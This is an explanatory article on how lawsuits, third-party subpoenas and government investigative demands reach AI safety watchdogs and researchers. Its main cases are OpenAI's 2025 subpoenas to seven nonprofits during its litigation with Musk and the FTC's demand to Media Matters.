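# Legal exposure of AI safety watchdogs and researchers: lawsuits, subpoenas and the protections against them

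## Who watches AI companies, and how the law can reach them

AI watchdogs are people and groups outside AI companies who monitor what those companies build and promise, and publish what they find. Some are advocacy nonprofits that write reports, organise open letters and lobby for regulation. Others are university labs, journalists, and independent testers who try to make an AI model fail or misbehave, a practice called red teaming.

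Most AI watchdogs have no legal department, while the companies they write about have large ones. The Midas Project, which published a 50-page report on OpenAI's path from obscure nonprofit to household name, had a single employee in 2025, its founder Tyler Johnston, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. A university researcher can usually call on the university's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the university, which may care more about ending a dispute than winning it. Large newspapers have lawyers with experience of subpoenas, but independent testers often have no lawyer at all.

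Watchdogs risk more than money. Many rely on confidential sources inside the companies, and once the other side in a legal dispute has read a source's name in an email, the watchdog can't make it secret again. Testers also depend on the companies for access, because the leading commercial models run on their owners' computers and studying one usually requires an account with its owner.

### Five legal routes

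A company can sue over the publication itself, usually for defamation, which broadly means a false and damaging statement made with some degree of fault. A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a suit whose aim or effect is to burden someone for speaking on a public matter. Many US states have anti-SLAPP statutes that let the defendant ask for early dismissal and often recover legal fees from the plaintiff.

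A company can also sue over how a report's author gathered the data, and the author can lose even if the report is accurate. The company usually claims a breach of its terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use a website or an AI model, which may forbid automated copying or certain kinds of testing. Some companies add a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised computer access.

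A third-party subpoena is a legally binding demand for records or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. It involves no accusation against the recipient. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received one in 2025 as part of the company's court fight with Elon Musk, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

A federal agency or a state attorney general can often send a civil investigative demand, which compels a person to hand over records before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Prosecutors can also subpoena journalists. In July 2026 the US Justice Department withdrew subpoenas it had sent to New York Times reporters to find their source, after a judge pointed out that it had ignored the precedent on subpoenaing the press. Techdirt's *Subpoenas* page describes the hearing.

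A company can stop a tester's research immediately, without going to court, by closing the tester's account. Its terms of service nearly always permit this, and the tester may have no practical way to appeal.

### A third-party subpoena, step by step

An AI company in a lawsuit with a competitor may believe that a small nonprofit holds useful emails. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the outer limit on what the company can get. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case" (EDRM, *Rule 26*). To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, which side can get the information more easily, the parties' resources, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether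 the burden of finding it outweighs the likely benefit.

Under Rule 45, the company's own lawyer can fill in and sign a subpoena without a judge reading it first. *Rule 45. Subpoena*, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires the lawyer to send a copy to the other parties in the lawsuit before the subpoena is delivered. Any adult who is not a party can then deliver it to the recipient anywhere in the United States. It can call for documents only at a place within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business.

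Subpoenas for testimony may soon be easier to deliver. In September 2026 a committee of the Judicial Conference (2026), the policy-making body of the federal courts, recommended letting the person delivering such a subpoena leave it at the witness's home with another resident or send it by mail with proof of receipt. The proposal would also give witnesses 14 days' notice before they testify. The Supreme Court would have to adopt the change and send it to Congress before it took effect.

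The nonprofit has 14 days after receiving a subpoena for documents to object in writing, or less if the compliance date comes sooner. The objection goes to the company's lawyer and requires no court filing, so it costs little. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 45 Subpoenas to Non-Parties, Second Edition* (2021), a guide by a legal research institute, explains that a timely objection suspends the duty to hand anything over until a court orders it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press likewise advises journalists, in *Filing an objection or a notice of intent*, to object within 14 days, so that the side that wants the records has to go to court.

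A recipient who misses the deadline for written objections usually loses the right to object, though courts make exceptions, for instance where the subpoena is plainly too broad and the recipient acted in good faith. Courts also expect specific objections and tend to disregard boilerplate. This is hard for an outsider who has never followed the case and can hardly tell which of its emails are relevant, and the Sedona Conference urges judges to make allowances. A written objection has no effect on a demand to testify. For that, the recipient needs a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, from the law firm Potter Anderson, adds a third option, a protective order, with which a judge can restrict what the other side may see or do with the material. Someone who ignores the subpoena risks being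 held in contempt of court.

The lawyers then negotiate. The nonprofit's lawyer might offer emails from one year instead of five, or from two people's accounts instead of everyone's, and explain what a full search would cost. Both sides have reasons to compromise. One for the sender is that courts have declined to punish senders who tried in good faith to narrow their demands. Many subpoenas never come before a judge.

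If the talks fail, the company can file a motion to compel, which asks a court to order production. Rule 45 sets no deadline for this, so a nonprofit that objected in March may hear nothing until the autumn. Because it should keep the documents in the meantime, the Sedona Conference suggests that it name a date after which it will stop keeping them. The motion normally goes to the federal court where the documents are due, which tends to be near the recipient. That judge may know nothing about the main lawsuit, and can transfer the dispute to the court handling it if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional.

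The judge must cancel or modify a subpoena that allows too little time, exceeds the 100-mile limit, demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. For an advocacy group, the most important privilege is often the associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of its donors, members and internal communications. To decide whether a burden is undue, the judge weighs the relevance of the documents and the sender's need for them against the work of producing them. The judge also considers the breadth of the request, the period it covers, the precision of its wording and the recipient's status as an outsider to the lawsuit. The recipient has to prove the burden, which some courts call a heavy task, so an estimate in hours and dollars is far more effective than a general complaint. Judges are more willing to narrow a subpoena than to cancel it.

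### Who pays

A group that receives a subpoena has to spend money whether it complies or resists. To comply, it has to search its files, have a lawyer review the results, and list and describe every document it withholds as privileged. If it resists, it has to pay a lawyer to argue its case.

Rule 45 gives outsiders some protection from the first kind of cost. A court that orders production over an objection must protect a non-party from "significant expense". In *Legal Voice v. Stormans, Inc*, Judge Tashima (2013) held for the federal appeals court covering the western states that this protection is mandatory. If the cost is significant, the side that wants the documents must pay enough that the remainder is not. There is no fixed threshold. Courts have found costs of $20,000, $9,000 and, in one case, $43 for copying and posting eleven sheets of paper to be significant. Another court held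 that $15,000 was not significant for a national company that had given no figures on its revenue.

The later history of that case shows how far the protection goes. Legal Voice is an advocacy group in Washington state that had helped draft the state's rules on dispensing emergency contraception. A pharmacy and two pharmacists sued over the rules and demanded fourteen categories of documents from the group. The trial judge allowed six. Legal Voice said it had incurred $108,714.53 in costs before the appeal. After the appeals court sent the case back, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Stormans Incorporated et al v. Selecky et al* (2015), accepted only $16,897.94 of that as the cost of compliance. It left the group to bear $5,000 and awarded it the remaining $11,897.94.

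Most of the difference was the cost of resisting. The judge held that fees for reviewing and producing documents count as compliance, but fees for fighting the subpoena do not. Outside lawyers had billed 308.9 hours before the appeal, and he counted about 11 of them. He awarded a further $103,867.88 for the successful appeal, but that came in January 2015, more than six years after his first order on the subpoena. The case is extreme, and the judge blamed both sides for turning a dispute worth $10,000 to $20,000 into one worth a quarter of a million. He remarked that such disputes usually end amicably and cheaply. Even the undisputed part, finding the documents, would hurt a small group. Legal Voice's administrator claimed 160 hours for it, which the judge cut by a fifth, leaving more than three working weeks. At the Midas Project, that work would have fallen to Johnston.

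A non-party can also lose its claim to repayment by handing over disputed documents early without warning the other side that it will ask for the money. To keep the claim, it has to object, wait for the motion to compel, and produce the documents under a court order. Corporations dislike this too, since they receive such subpoenas themselves. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, told the federal rules committee in October 2025 that Rule 45 "rarely makes non-parties whole" and asked for a clear requirement of repayment.

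A weak claim against a watchdog is dangerous because the defendant has to pay for much of the defense before anyone rules on the evidence. The first test is usually a motion to dismiss, at which the judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so a well-drafted complaint can survive even if its facts are wrong. Discovery comes next and is often the most expensive stage. Even a defendant who then wins on the evidence has already paid for all this, and in the United States each side normally bears its own legal fees.

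Vu (2025), in *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, explains that the stricter anti-SLAPP statutes freeze discovery while the judge decides whether to dismiss. Federal courts disagree on whether the state statutes apply in their courtrooms. The statutes also work only against complaints and the claims in them, so they don't cover a subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit. A judge can punish a sender who abuses the subpoena process, but asking for too much carries little risk on its own. In the Legal Voice dispute, Judge Tashima upheld a refusal to punish the pharmacists even though they had lost on eight of their fourteen categories.

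### Why courts allow it

There is still a good case for discovery. Before the Federal Rules, parties learned the facts mainly from each other's formal pleadings, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington says the Rules made trials more "a search for the truth". Discovery has to extend to people outside the lawsuit, because otherwise a party could keep awkward evidence out of reach by leaving it with a friend.

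Some watchdogs are also involved in the disputes themselves. Legal Voice had lobbied for the rules at issue and represented people who joined the lawsuit to defend those rules. The judge made it hand over the messages it had sent to the officials who made the rules, but let it keep its internal discussions private.

Companies can have sound reasons to subpoena their critics' records. Criticism is sometimes false, and a company that counts as a public figure cannot win a defamation suit without clear and convincing evidence that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The best evidence of what an author knew is the author's own notes and emails, so the rule that protects critics also makes their private files relevant. A rival may also have paid for the criticism, or someone may have taken the data improperly, and the company can seldom establish either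 without records. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the company's subpoenas as routine fact-finding in its fight with Musk, who has an AI business of his own.

Watchdogs use the same tools when they sue. Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze the development of the most advanced AI (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). If the case reaches discovery, the nonprofits can demand the companies' internal documents. The companies can also demand the nonprofits' documents, and Rule 45 will not protect the nonprofits from significant expense, because that protection covers only people who are neither a party nor a party's officer.

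## OpenAI's subpoenas to seven nonprofits

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming they had enriched themselves by straying from the nonprofit's mission. At trial he sought $134 billion in damages and a return to the nonprofit structure, according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

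Many charities, like Musk, objected to OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. They feared that investors would end up with assets meant for the public. California faced a similar problem in the 1990s, and it let nonprofit health insurers become ordinary companies only after they had put their charitable assets into independent foundations. More than 60 organisations joined a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI to press for something similar, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). So a nonprofit could share Musk's opposition to the restructuring for reasons unrelated to him.

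In February 2025 Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and its board unanimously rejected it. On April 9 OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI, accusing Musk of a "relentless" campaign to harm the company through press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, a pretextual demand for corporate records, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid" (OpenAI, 2025). It asked the court to stop him and make him pay for the damage. The counterclaims' opening list of his methods does not include secret payments to nonprofits.

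In August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the counterclaims (PYMNTS, *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*). That gave OpenAI a plausible reason to question outsiders, because if Musk had paid a group to attack OpenAI, the payment might have been part of the alleged campaign. Later that month, OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing his offer. According to the same filing, neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent (Fortune, 2025). The filing helps explain why OpenAI also asked nonprofits about Meta.

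### The recipients

The seven nonprofits that disclosed their subpoenas had all criticised OpenAI's restructuring, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) in The Verge.

Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, a California bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It had also filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, offering the court arguments without joining the lawsuit. The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's one-person watchdog, had published *The OpenAI Files* and organised an open letter on the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. The campaign group Ekō had run its own petition. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had backed another open letter, *Not For Private Gain*.

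The San Francisco Foundation, a grant maker, belonged to Eyes on OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. OpenAI had better grounds for asking about FLI's links to Musk, who gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The seventh recipient was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

OpenAI's reason for linking CANI to Musk was thin. CANI's chair, an LSAT instructor named Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI called him a "prop" used to hide an opponent's identity, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners of the house were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street's old name, Tesla Street.

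OpenAI subpoenaed some individuals as well as their organisations. In early August, a sheriff's deputy brought two subpoenas to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. One was for Encode and the other was for Calvin himself. On August 19, a man from an Oklahoma firm called Smoking Gun Investigations knocked on Johnston's door while he was away in California. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for his organisation and one for him. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received a subpoena in August, and the institute received one on October 2.

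### What OpenAI demanded

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the requests to Encode so that people could judge them. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine in *OpenAI #15*. In the table below, "Musk" includes his companies and associates.

| Request | What Encode was to hand over | Whose involvement mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on the founding of Encode | Musk |
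| 2 | Documents on coordination over Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, FLI |
| 3 | Messages exchanged about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg, FLI |
| 4 | Documents on actual or potential gifts, grants, loans or investments | Musk |
| 5 | Every source of funds, with amounts and dates | Anyone |
| 6 | All documents and messages on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any possible change to it | Anyone |
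| 7 | All documents and messages on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Anyone |
| 8 | Documents on coordination over an open letter to OpenAI | Musk |
| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 offer or any other bid for OpenAI | Anyone |

Six of the nine concern Musk, Meta, FLI or a takeover bid. Encode could answer most of these in a sentence, because Calvin said Musk had never funded the group or spoken to it.

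Requests 5, 6 and 7 are much broader. OpenAI already had its own governance records, so Request 6 would mainly have revealed who had been talking to Encode and what they had told the group. Request 7 mentions possible coordination with Musk only as one example of what OpenAI wanted. It covered Calvin's private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, at a time when the legislature was still debating the bill.

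OpenAI made similar demands of The Midas Project, asking for all its funding sources, everything it had on OpenAI's governance, and documents on any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. Johnston said OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about the restructuring. Some of the sources for *The OpenAI Files* had spoken to him in confidence, and the signatories of the open letter had given him private information.

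OpenAI asked LASST for everything it had on two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. SB 1047 was an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* notes that the original version of AB 501 would have blocked OpenAI's conversion, but legislators amended it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said OpenAI had asked the foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and had also asked for everything it had on OpenAI's structure. The foundation had met with OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

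### The magistrate judge's orders

A magistrate judge was already handling the dispute over how much OpenAI could demand in discovery. The magistrate had at first let OpenAI look into Musk's takeover efforts and his past plans for the company. In August 2025, the magistrate said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" OpenAI was seeking by this route.

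Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI already had the documents about the bid from Musk and xAI, and that the rest had no bearing on the current phase of the case. OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years". It also had a fair point that if Musk's side had discussed the bid mostly aloud, as his lawyers maintained, OpenAI had more need to question the people involved under oath. Malay Mail (2025) reported both sides' arguments.

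The magistrate sided with Musk. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on August 29 that OpenAI could not, for now, pursue further discovery on the offer or on any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it.

Calvin later wrote that the magistrate had chastised OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, which is a reasonable reading of the remark about scope. But the ruling was about the bid, so it undercut Request 9 and the questions about Meta's part in the offer. The demands about Encode's funders and its work on SB 53 raised different issues. The ruling postponed discovery on the bid without permanently barring it.

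### Kwon's explanation

Calvin stayed quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill. On October 10, 2025, he published his account on X, writing that OpenAI had used its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

Kwon replied the same day. He wrote that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that an AI safety organisation would side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He described subpoenas as a routine way to find out, and said that they accused nobody and that a group without relevant information could reply that it had none. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had made a similar case earlier,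 saying that the groups kept dodging the question of who paid them and that their backers might hold stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

Kwon also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual process server, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery. He called the word "all" in the request about SB 53 standard language that lawyers on both sides expect to narrow by negotiation.

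Negotiation does narrow many subpoenas. But it could have helped here only if there was a legitimate core to narrow the request to, and the only legitimate part of Request 7 was its closing clause about Musk. Kwon's suggestion that Encode could simply report having no documents also fails for this request, because Encode had worked on SB 53 and obviously had documents about it.

The explanation fits the other groups even less well. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the recipients, pointed out that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing in Musk's case, and that Encode's brief included information about its funding. He also noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief, apparently without being subpoenaed. He accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to ask outsiders about harassment by Musk,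 provided the requests were narrow and had some basis. The only basis he could see was that the groups opposed the restructuring, and all of them had also publicly criticised Musk.

Kwon answered in a second post that several organisations, some newly formed, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about their funding and coordination. By that reasoning, almost anyone who agreed with Musk about the restructuring could come under suspicion. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, called the reasoning ridiculous because most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring.

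Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be putting his career at risk by speaking up, but that "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him with public information and could engage with SB 53 in other ways. He compared the episode with an earlier scandal over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff, which the company had corrected after an outcry. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work."

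Nobody has established that OpenAI's leaders wanted to frighten opponents of the restructuring or supporters of SB 53. The technology journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests as they stood rather than blaming the lawyers. He insisted that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on how to harmonise it with other rules. Those comments included a letter to Newsom's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

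### The associational privilege, applied to two requests

A court might have protected Encode under a First Amendment privilege that began with the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP from the state, arguing that it had not registered as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge ordered the NAACP to produce its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP handed over nearly everything except the names, and the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt.

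The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama couldn't explain why it needed the names of ordinary members to decide whether the organisation had to register. Forcing a group to identify its supporters can therefore violate their freedom of association even where no law forbids them to associate. The privilege also applies in private lawsuits, because a court compels the disclosure. It limits demands from officials too, the issue in *First Choice v. Davenport*, a dispute over a state attorney general's subpoena for the names of a charity's donors.

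The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, turned this into a test for discovery in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, and demanded internal messages from the campaign behind it. The court held that a group resisting such a demand must first plausibly show that disclosure would lead to harassment or loss of members, or otherwise discourage people from associating with it. The campaign met this fairly low standard with a sworn statement from one of its leaders, although the court found the statement short on detail.

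The party seeking the documents must then show that the information is "highly relevant" to the claims or defences in the case, a stricter test than ordinary relevance. It must also have tailored the request carefully and be unable to get the information elsewhere. The court weighs all this against the importance of the lawsuit and the strength of the First Amendment interest. *Perry* protected only private messages among the core group that planned the campaign's strategy, so what the campaign had told voters stayed open to discovery.

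The test gives Encode little help against Request 4, which covers money from Musk. The request is narrow and concerns one possible donor, who is already a party to the lawsuit, so nobody else's name is at stake. A hidden payment from Musk to a group attacking OpenAI could also fit the counterclaims. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how such funding would be relevant, given how speculative the links were. OpenAI could also have asked Musk directly, though it might reply that his side's account of its dealings had left gaps, as with the unwritten discussions of the bid. A judge could reasonably have ordered Encode to answer, and Encode could have settled the matter with a short statement that it had received no such money.

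Request 7, on SB 53, would probably fail. Encode could easily show a chilling effect, since former OpenAI employees would hesitate to help a group whose emails might be turned over to their old employer. OpenAI would then have to explain how a bill on AI transparency was highly relevant to a lawsuit about whether its founders had betrayed a charity, or to the claim that Musk had harassed the company. The only link is the theory that Musk was behind the bill, and OpenAI could have tested that theory by requesting only documents that involved him.

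Encode had weaker First Amendment protection for its messages to legislators, because *Perry* shields internal strategy. Legal Voice had to hand over its messages to state officials, but those officials had written the rules at issue in that lawsuit. SB 53 was not at issue in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, so a judge could have rejected most of Request 7 as irrelevant without reaching the First Amendment.

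*Perry* does not bind courts everywhere. A dispute over Johnston's subpoena would probably have begun near his home in Oklahoma, which is in the Tenth Circuit. Courts there follow *Grandbouche v. Clancy* (1987) and weigh how relevant the information is, how much the requesting party needs it, whether it is available elsewhere and what kind of information it is. The demand for every funder of the Midas Project would look weak under either approach.

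Rulings against the privilege are also hard to appeal. Later in the Proposition 8 case, the trial court ordered two groups that had campaigned against the measure, but were not parties to the lawsuit, to produce documents. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeal because they had not yet disobeyed the order and been held in contempt. A small nonprofit that loses such a ruling may therefore have to either hand over its files or risk a contempt penalty in order to appeal.

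### What became of the subpoenas

Encode objected in writing and told OpenAI it would hand over no documents. Calvin said the company never replied. Kwon said the lawyers' exchanges were civil, and that Encode's side denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Neither man described any attempt to get a court order against Encode, so OpenAI seems to have let the demand lapse. FLI had received its subpoena only eight days before Kwon wrote that discovery was over.

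Lawyers told Johnston that he didn't have to produce everything, and he told Field in October that he had so far avoided doing so. Bell and FLI's Anthony Aguirre complained to Field about the breadth of the demands but did not mention handing anything over. For Encode at least, a timely written objection, the cheapest protection in Rule 45, was enough. But no judge ruled on that objection, so the next nonprofit has no decision from that dispute to cite when a company asks for its lobbying emails.

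The restructuring went ahead after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it in October 2025, with conditions on oversight. Johnston had suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork in the weeks before that decision. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but also with Kwon's account, because the discovery deadline in the Musk case fell in the same period.

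A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and OpenAI says the court has since affirmed the verdict. A subpoena depends on a live case, so OpenAI would need further proceedings against Musk, or a new lawsuit, to demand the same documents again.

On a web page about its history with Musk, OpenAI still says that he ran a smear campaign through intermediaries and that there is evidence he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The page doesn't name any of the seven nonprofits. This doesn't prove that they were independent of Musk, but OpenAI had good reason to publicise any payment from him that it found.

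### What the subpoenas cost

Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston said OpenAI could have found that figure in the group's public tax filing. A compliance bill of about $17,000, like the one the judge accepted in the Legal Voice case, would have used up more than a fifth of that income.

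Grimmelmann expected the searches OpenAI wanted to be expensive and a motion to quash to cost just as much. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Page called the subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism". Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, worried about what happens as AI companies gain AI agents that can do legal work. A company could then produce such demands at very little cost, while the recipients might still have to find and pay a lawyer.

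Calvin called the subpoena episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Bell complained that the subpoenas had distracted attention from the restructuring, which she thought was the real story.

The Midas Project also lost access to insurance. After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy a policy that would cover future legal costs, but every insurer he approached refused. At least one told him the reason was the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. Rule 45's protection against significant expense does not cover the loss of access to insurance. If a company sues the Midas Project over its next report, Johnston will have to find the money for a defence himself or find a lawyer who will take the case for free.

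## Government demands for watchdogs' records: Media Matters and First Choice

OpenAI could demand records from nonprofits only because it was in a lawsuit with Musk, and it lost that power when discovery closed. Government agencies can demand records without a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law, can send a civil investigative demand while it is still investigating whether anyone has broken the law. State attorneys general have similar powers, and some call their demands subpoenas.

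Unlike a group that receives a private subpoena, the recipient of an investigative demand has no complaint to explain what the case is about and no judge already available to settle arguments over scope. It can ask the agency to withdraw or narrow the demand, but the agency decides whether to agree. Rule 45's protection against significant expense doesn't apply, because it covers subpoenas in lawsuits. The main safeguard at this stage is a federal law that requires the FTC to state in each demand what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may violate.

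A demand is weaker than a subpoena in one respect, because the FTC cannot punish a group for ignoring it until a federal court has ordered the group to comply. The recipient therefore usually has to wait for the agency to go to court and raise its objections then, as the federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). This rule goes back to a 1927 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Claire Furnace*, and does little harm to an ordinary business. But a watchdog's sources may stop talking to it as soon as they hear about the demand. If the agency never goes to court, the demand can do this damage without a judge ever reviewing it.

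### What the FTC wanted from Media Matters

In November 2023, the nonprofit media watchdog Media Matters for America reported that X, Musk's social network, was showing companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. X sued it within days. Stephen Miller, then a private citizen and now the White House deputy chief of staff, posted on X that fraud was illegal and that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied within hours that his team was looking into the matter. The next day, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation.

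Texas soon demanded records on the group's internal operations, its funding for reporting on X, and its communications with employees of X and ten other organisations. Missouri later sent a demand too. In 2024, federal judges in Washington blocked both as probable retaliation for speech. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Texas ruling in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). It held that Media Matters could sue before Texas enforced its demand, because the demand was already making reporters censor themselves and disrupting the group's work with others.

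On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of records. These included the group's budgets, its regular financial statements and its method for evaluating news and sources. The FTC also asked for every study the group had carried out or commissioned on social media advertising or digital advertising platforms, along with the data and code needed to replicate it. An AI testing group that received such a request would have to give the government its full test data.

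The FTC also asked for all documents relating to thirteen other organisations that track or rate websites for content such as misinformation and hate speech, and all communications with anyone connected to them. Finally, it asked for everything Media Matters had produced or received in discovery in its litigation with X over advertiser boycotts. The government would thus also have received documents that a private opponent had obtained through a court.

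The FTC's demand did not include the explanation that the law requires. The agency attached only a general resolution that authorised investigations into violations of any law it enforces. It had adopted the resolution 16 months before the Media Matters article, and the resolution was valid for ten years. Media Matters sued on June 23, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC then added some explanation, seven weeks after sending the demand, and later refused to withdraw the demand.

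Media Matters also argued that the FTC has no authority over a nonprofit like itself. This would matter to many AI watchdogs, but the courts treated the case as one about free speech and left the question open.

### The test for retaliation

Officials violate the First Amendment if they punish someone for protected speech, even if they use a power they could lawfully use for another reason. A plaintiff must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the official did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the official's action.

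On August 15, 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that Media Matters would probably prove all this. She issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand while the case continued. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the injunction during its appeal, but the court refused on October 23 by two votes to one.

The FTC accepted that the 2023 article was protected speech, and it did not dispute the article's accuracy or the finding that its demand would deter an ordinary speaker. Media Matters had supported that finding with sworn statements that some former collaborators had reduced or ended contact and that fewer groups were inviting it to join their campaigns. It had also held back from reporting on the FTC's conditions for the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG.

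The FTC called these harms self-inflicted. The court had already rejected a similar argument in *Paxton*, finding that Media Matters acted reasonably when it avoided creating material it might have to hand over.

The remaining question was causation. Officials rarely announce an illegal motive, so courts accept circumstantial evidence, and Judges Patricia Millett and Robert Wilkins thought there was enough for a preliminary ruling. The demand came after almost two years of continuous lawsuits and investigations over the same article. It was very broad, covered editorial decisions, and lacked the required explanation.

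The judges also relied on remarks by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. While seeking the job in late 2024, he promised to stand up to "the radical left" and to investigate advertiser boycotts. In an interview, he said that progressives who were "fighting disinformation" would not give up just because of the election. As chairman, he hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, including one who had called it "scum of the earth".

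None of this proves why the FTC sent the demand. The two judges said that the ruling was tentative and the facts presumably unique. Courts presume that agencies act in good faith. Even if Media Matters had proved hostility at trial, the FTC could have won by showing that it would have sent the demand anyway.

### The case for the FTC

The FTC said the demand was part of an antitrust investigation. Advertisers may break antitrust law if they agree to leave a platform together, though each is free to leave on its own. The agency had seventeen demands outstanding to advertising trade associations, organisations that rate whether websites are safe for brands, and advocacy groups, and wanted to know whether they had conspired to withhold advertising from news outlets and platforms. Media Matters was a plausible recipient because it describes itself as helping activists "take direct action against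 offending media institutions".

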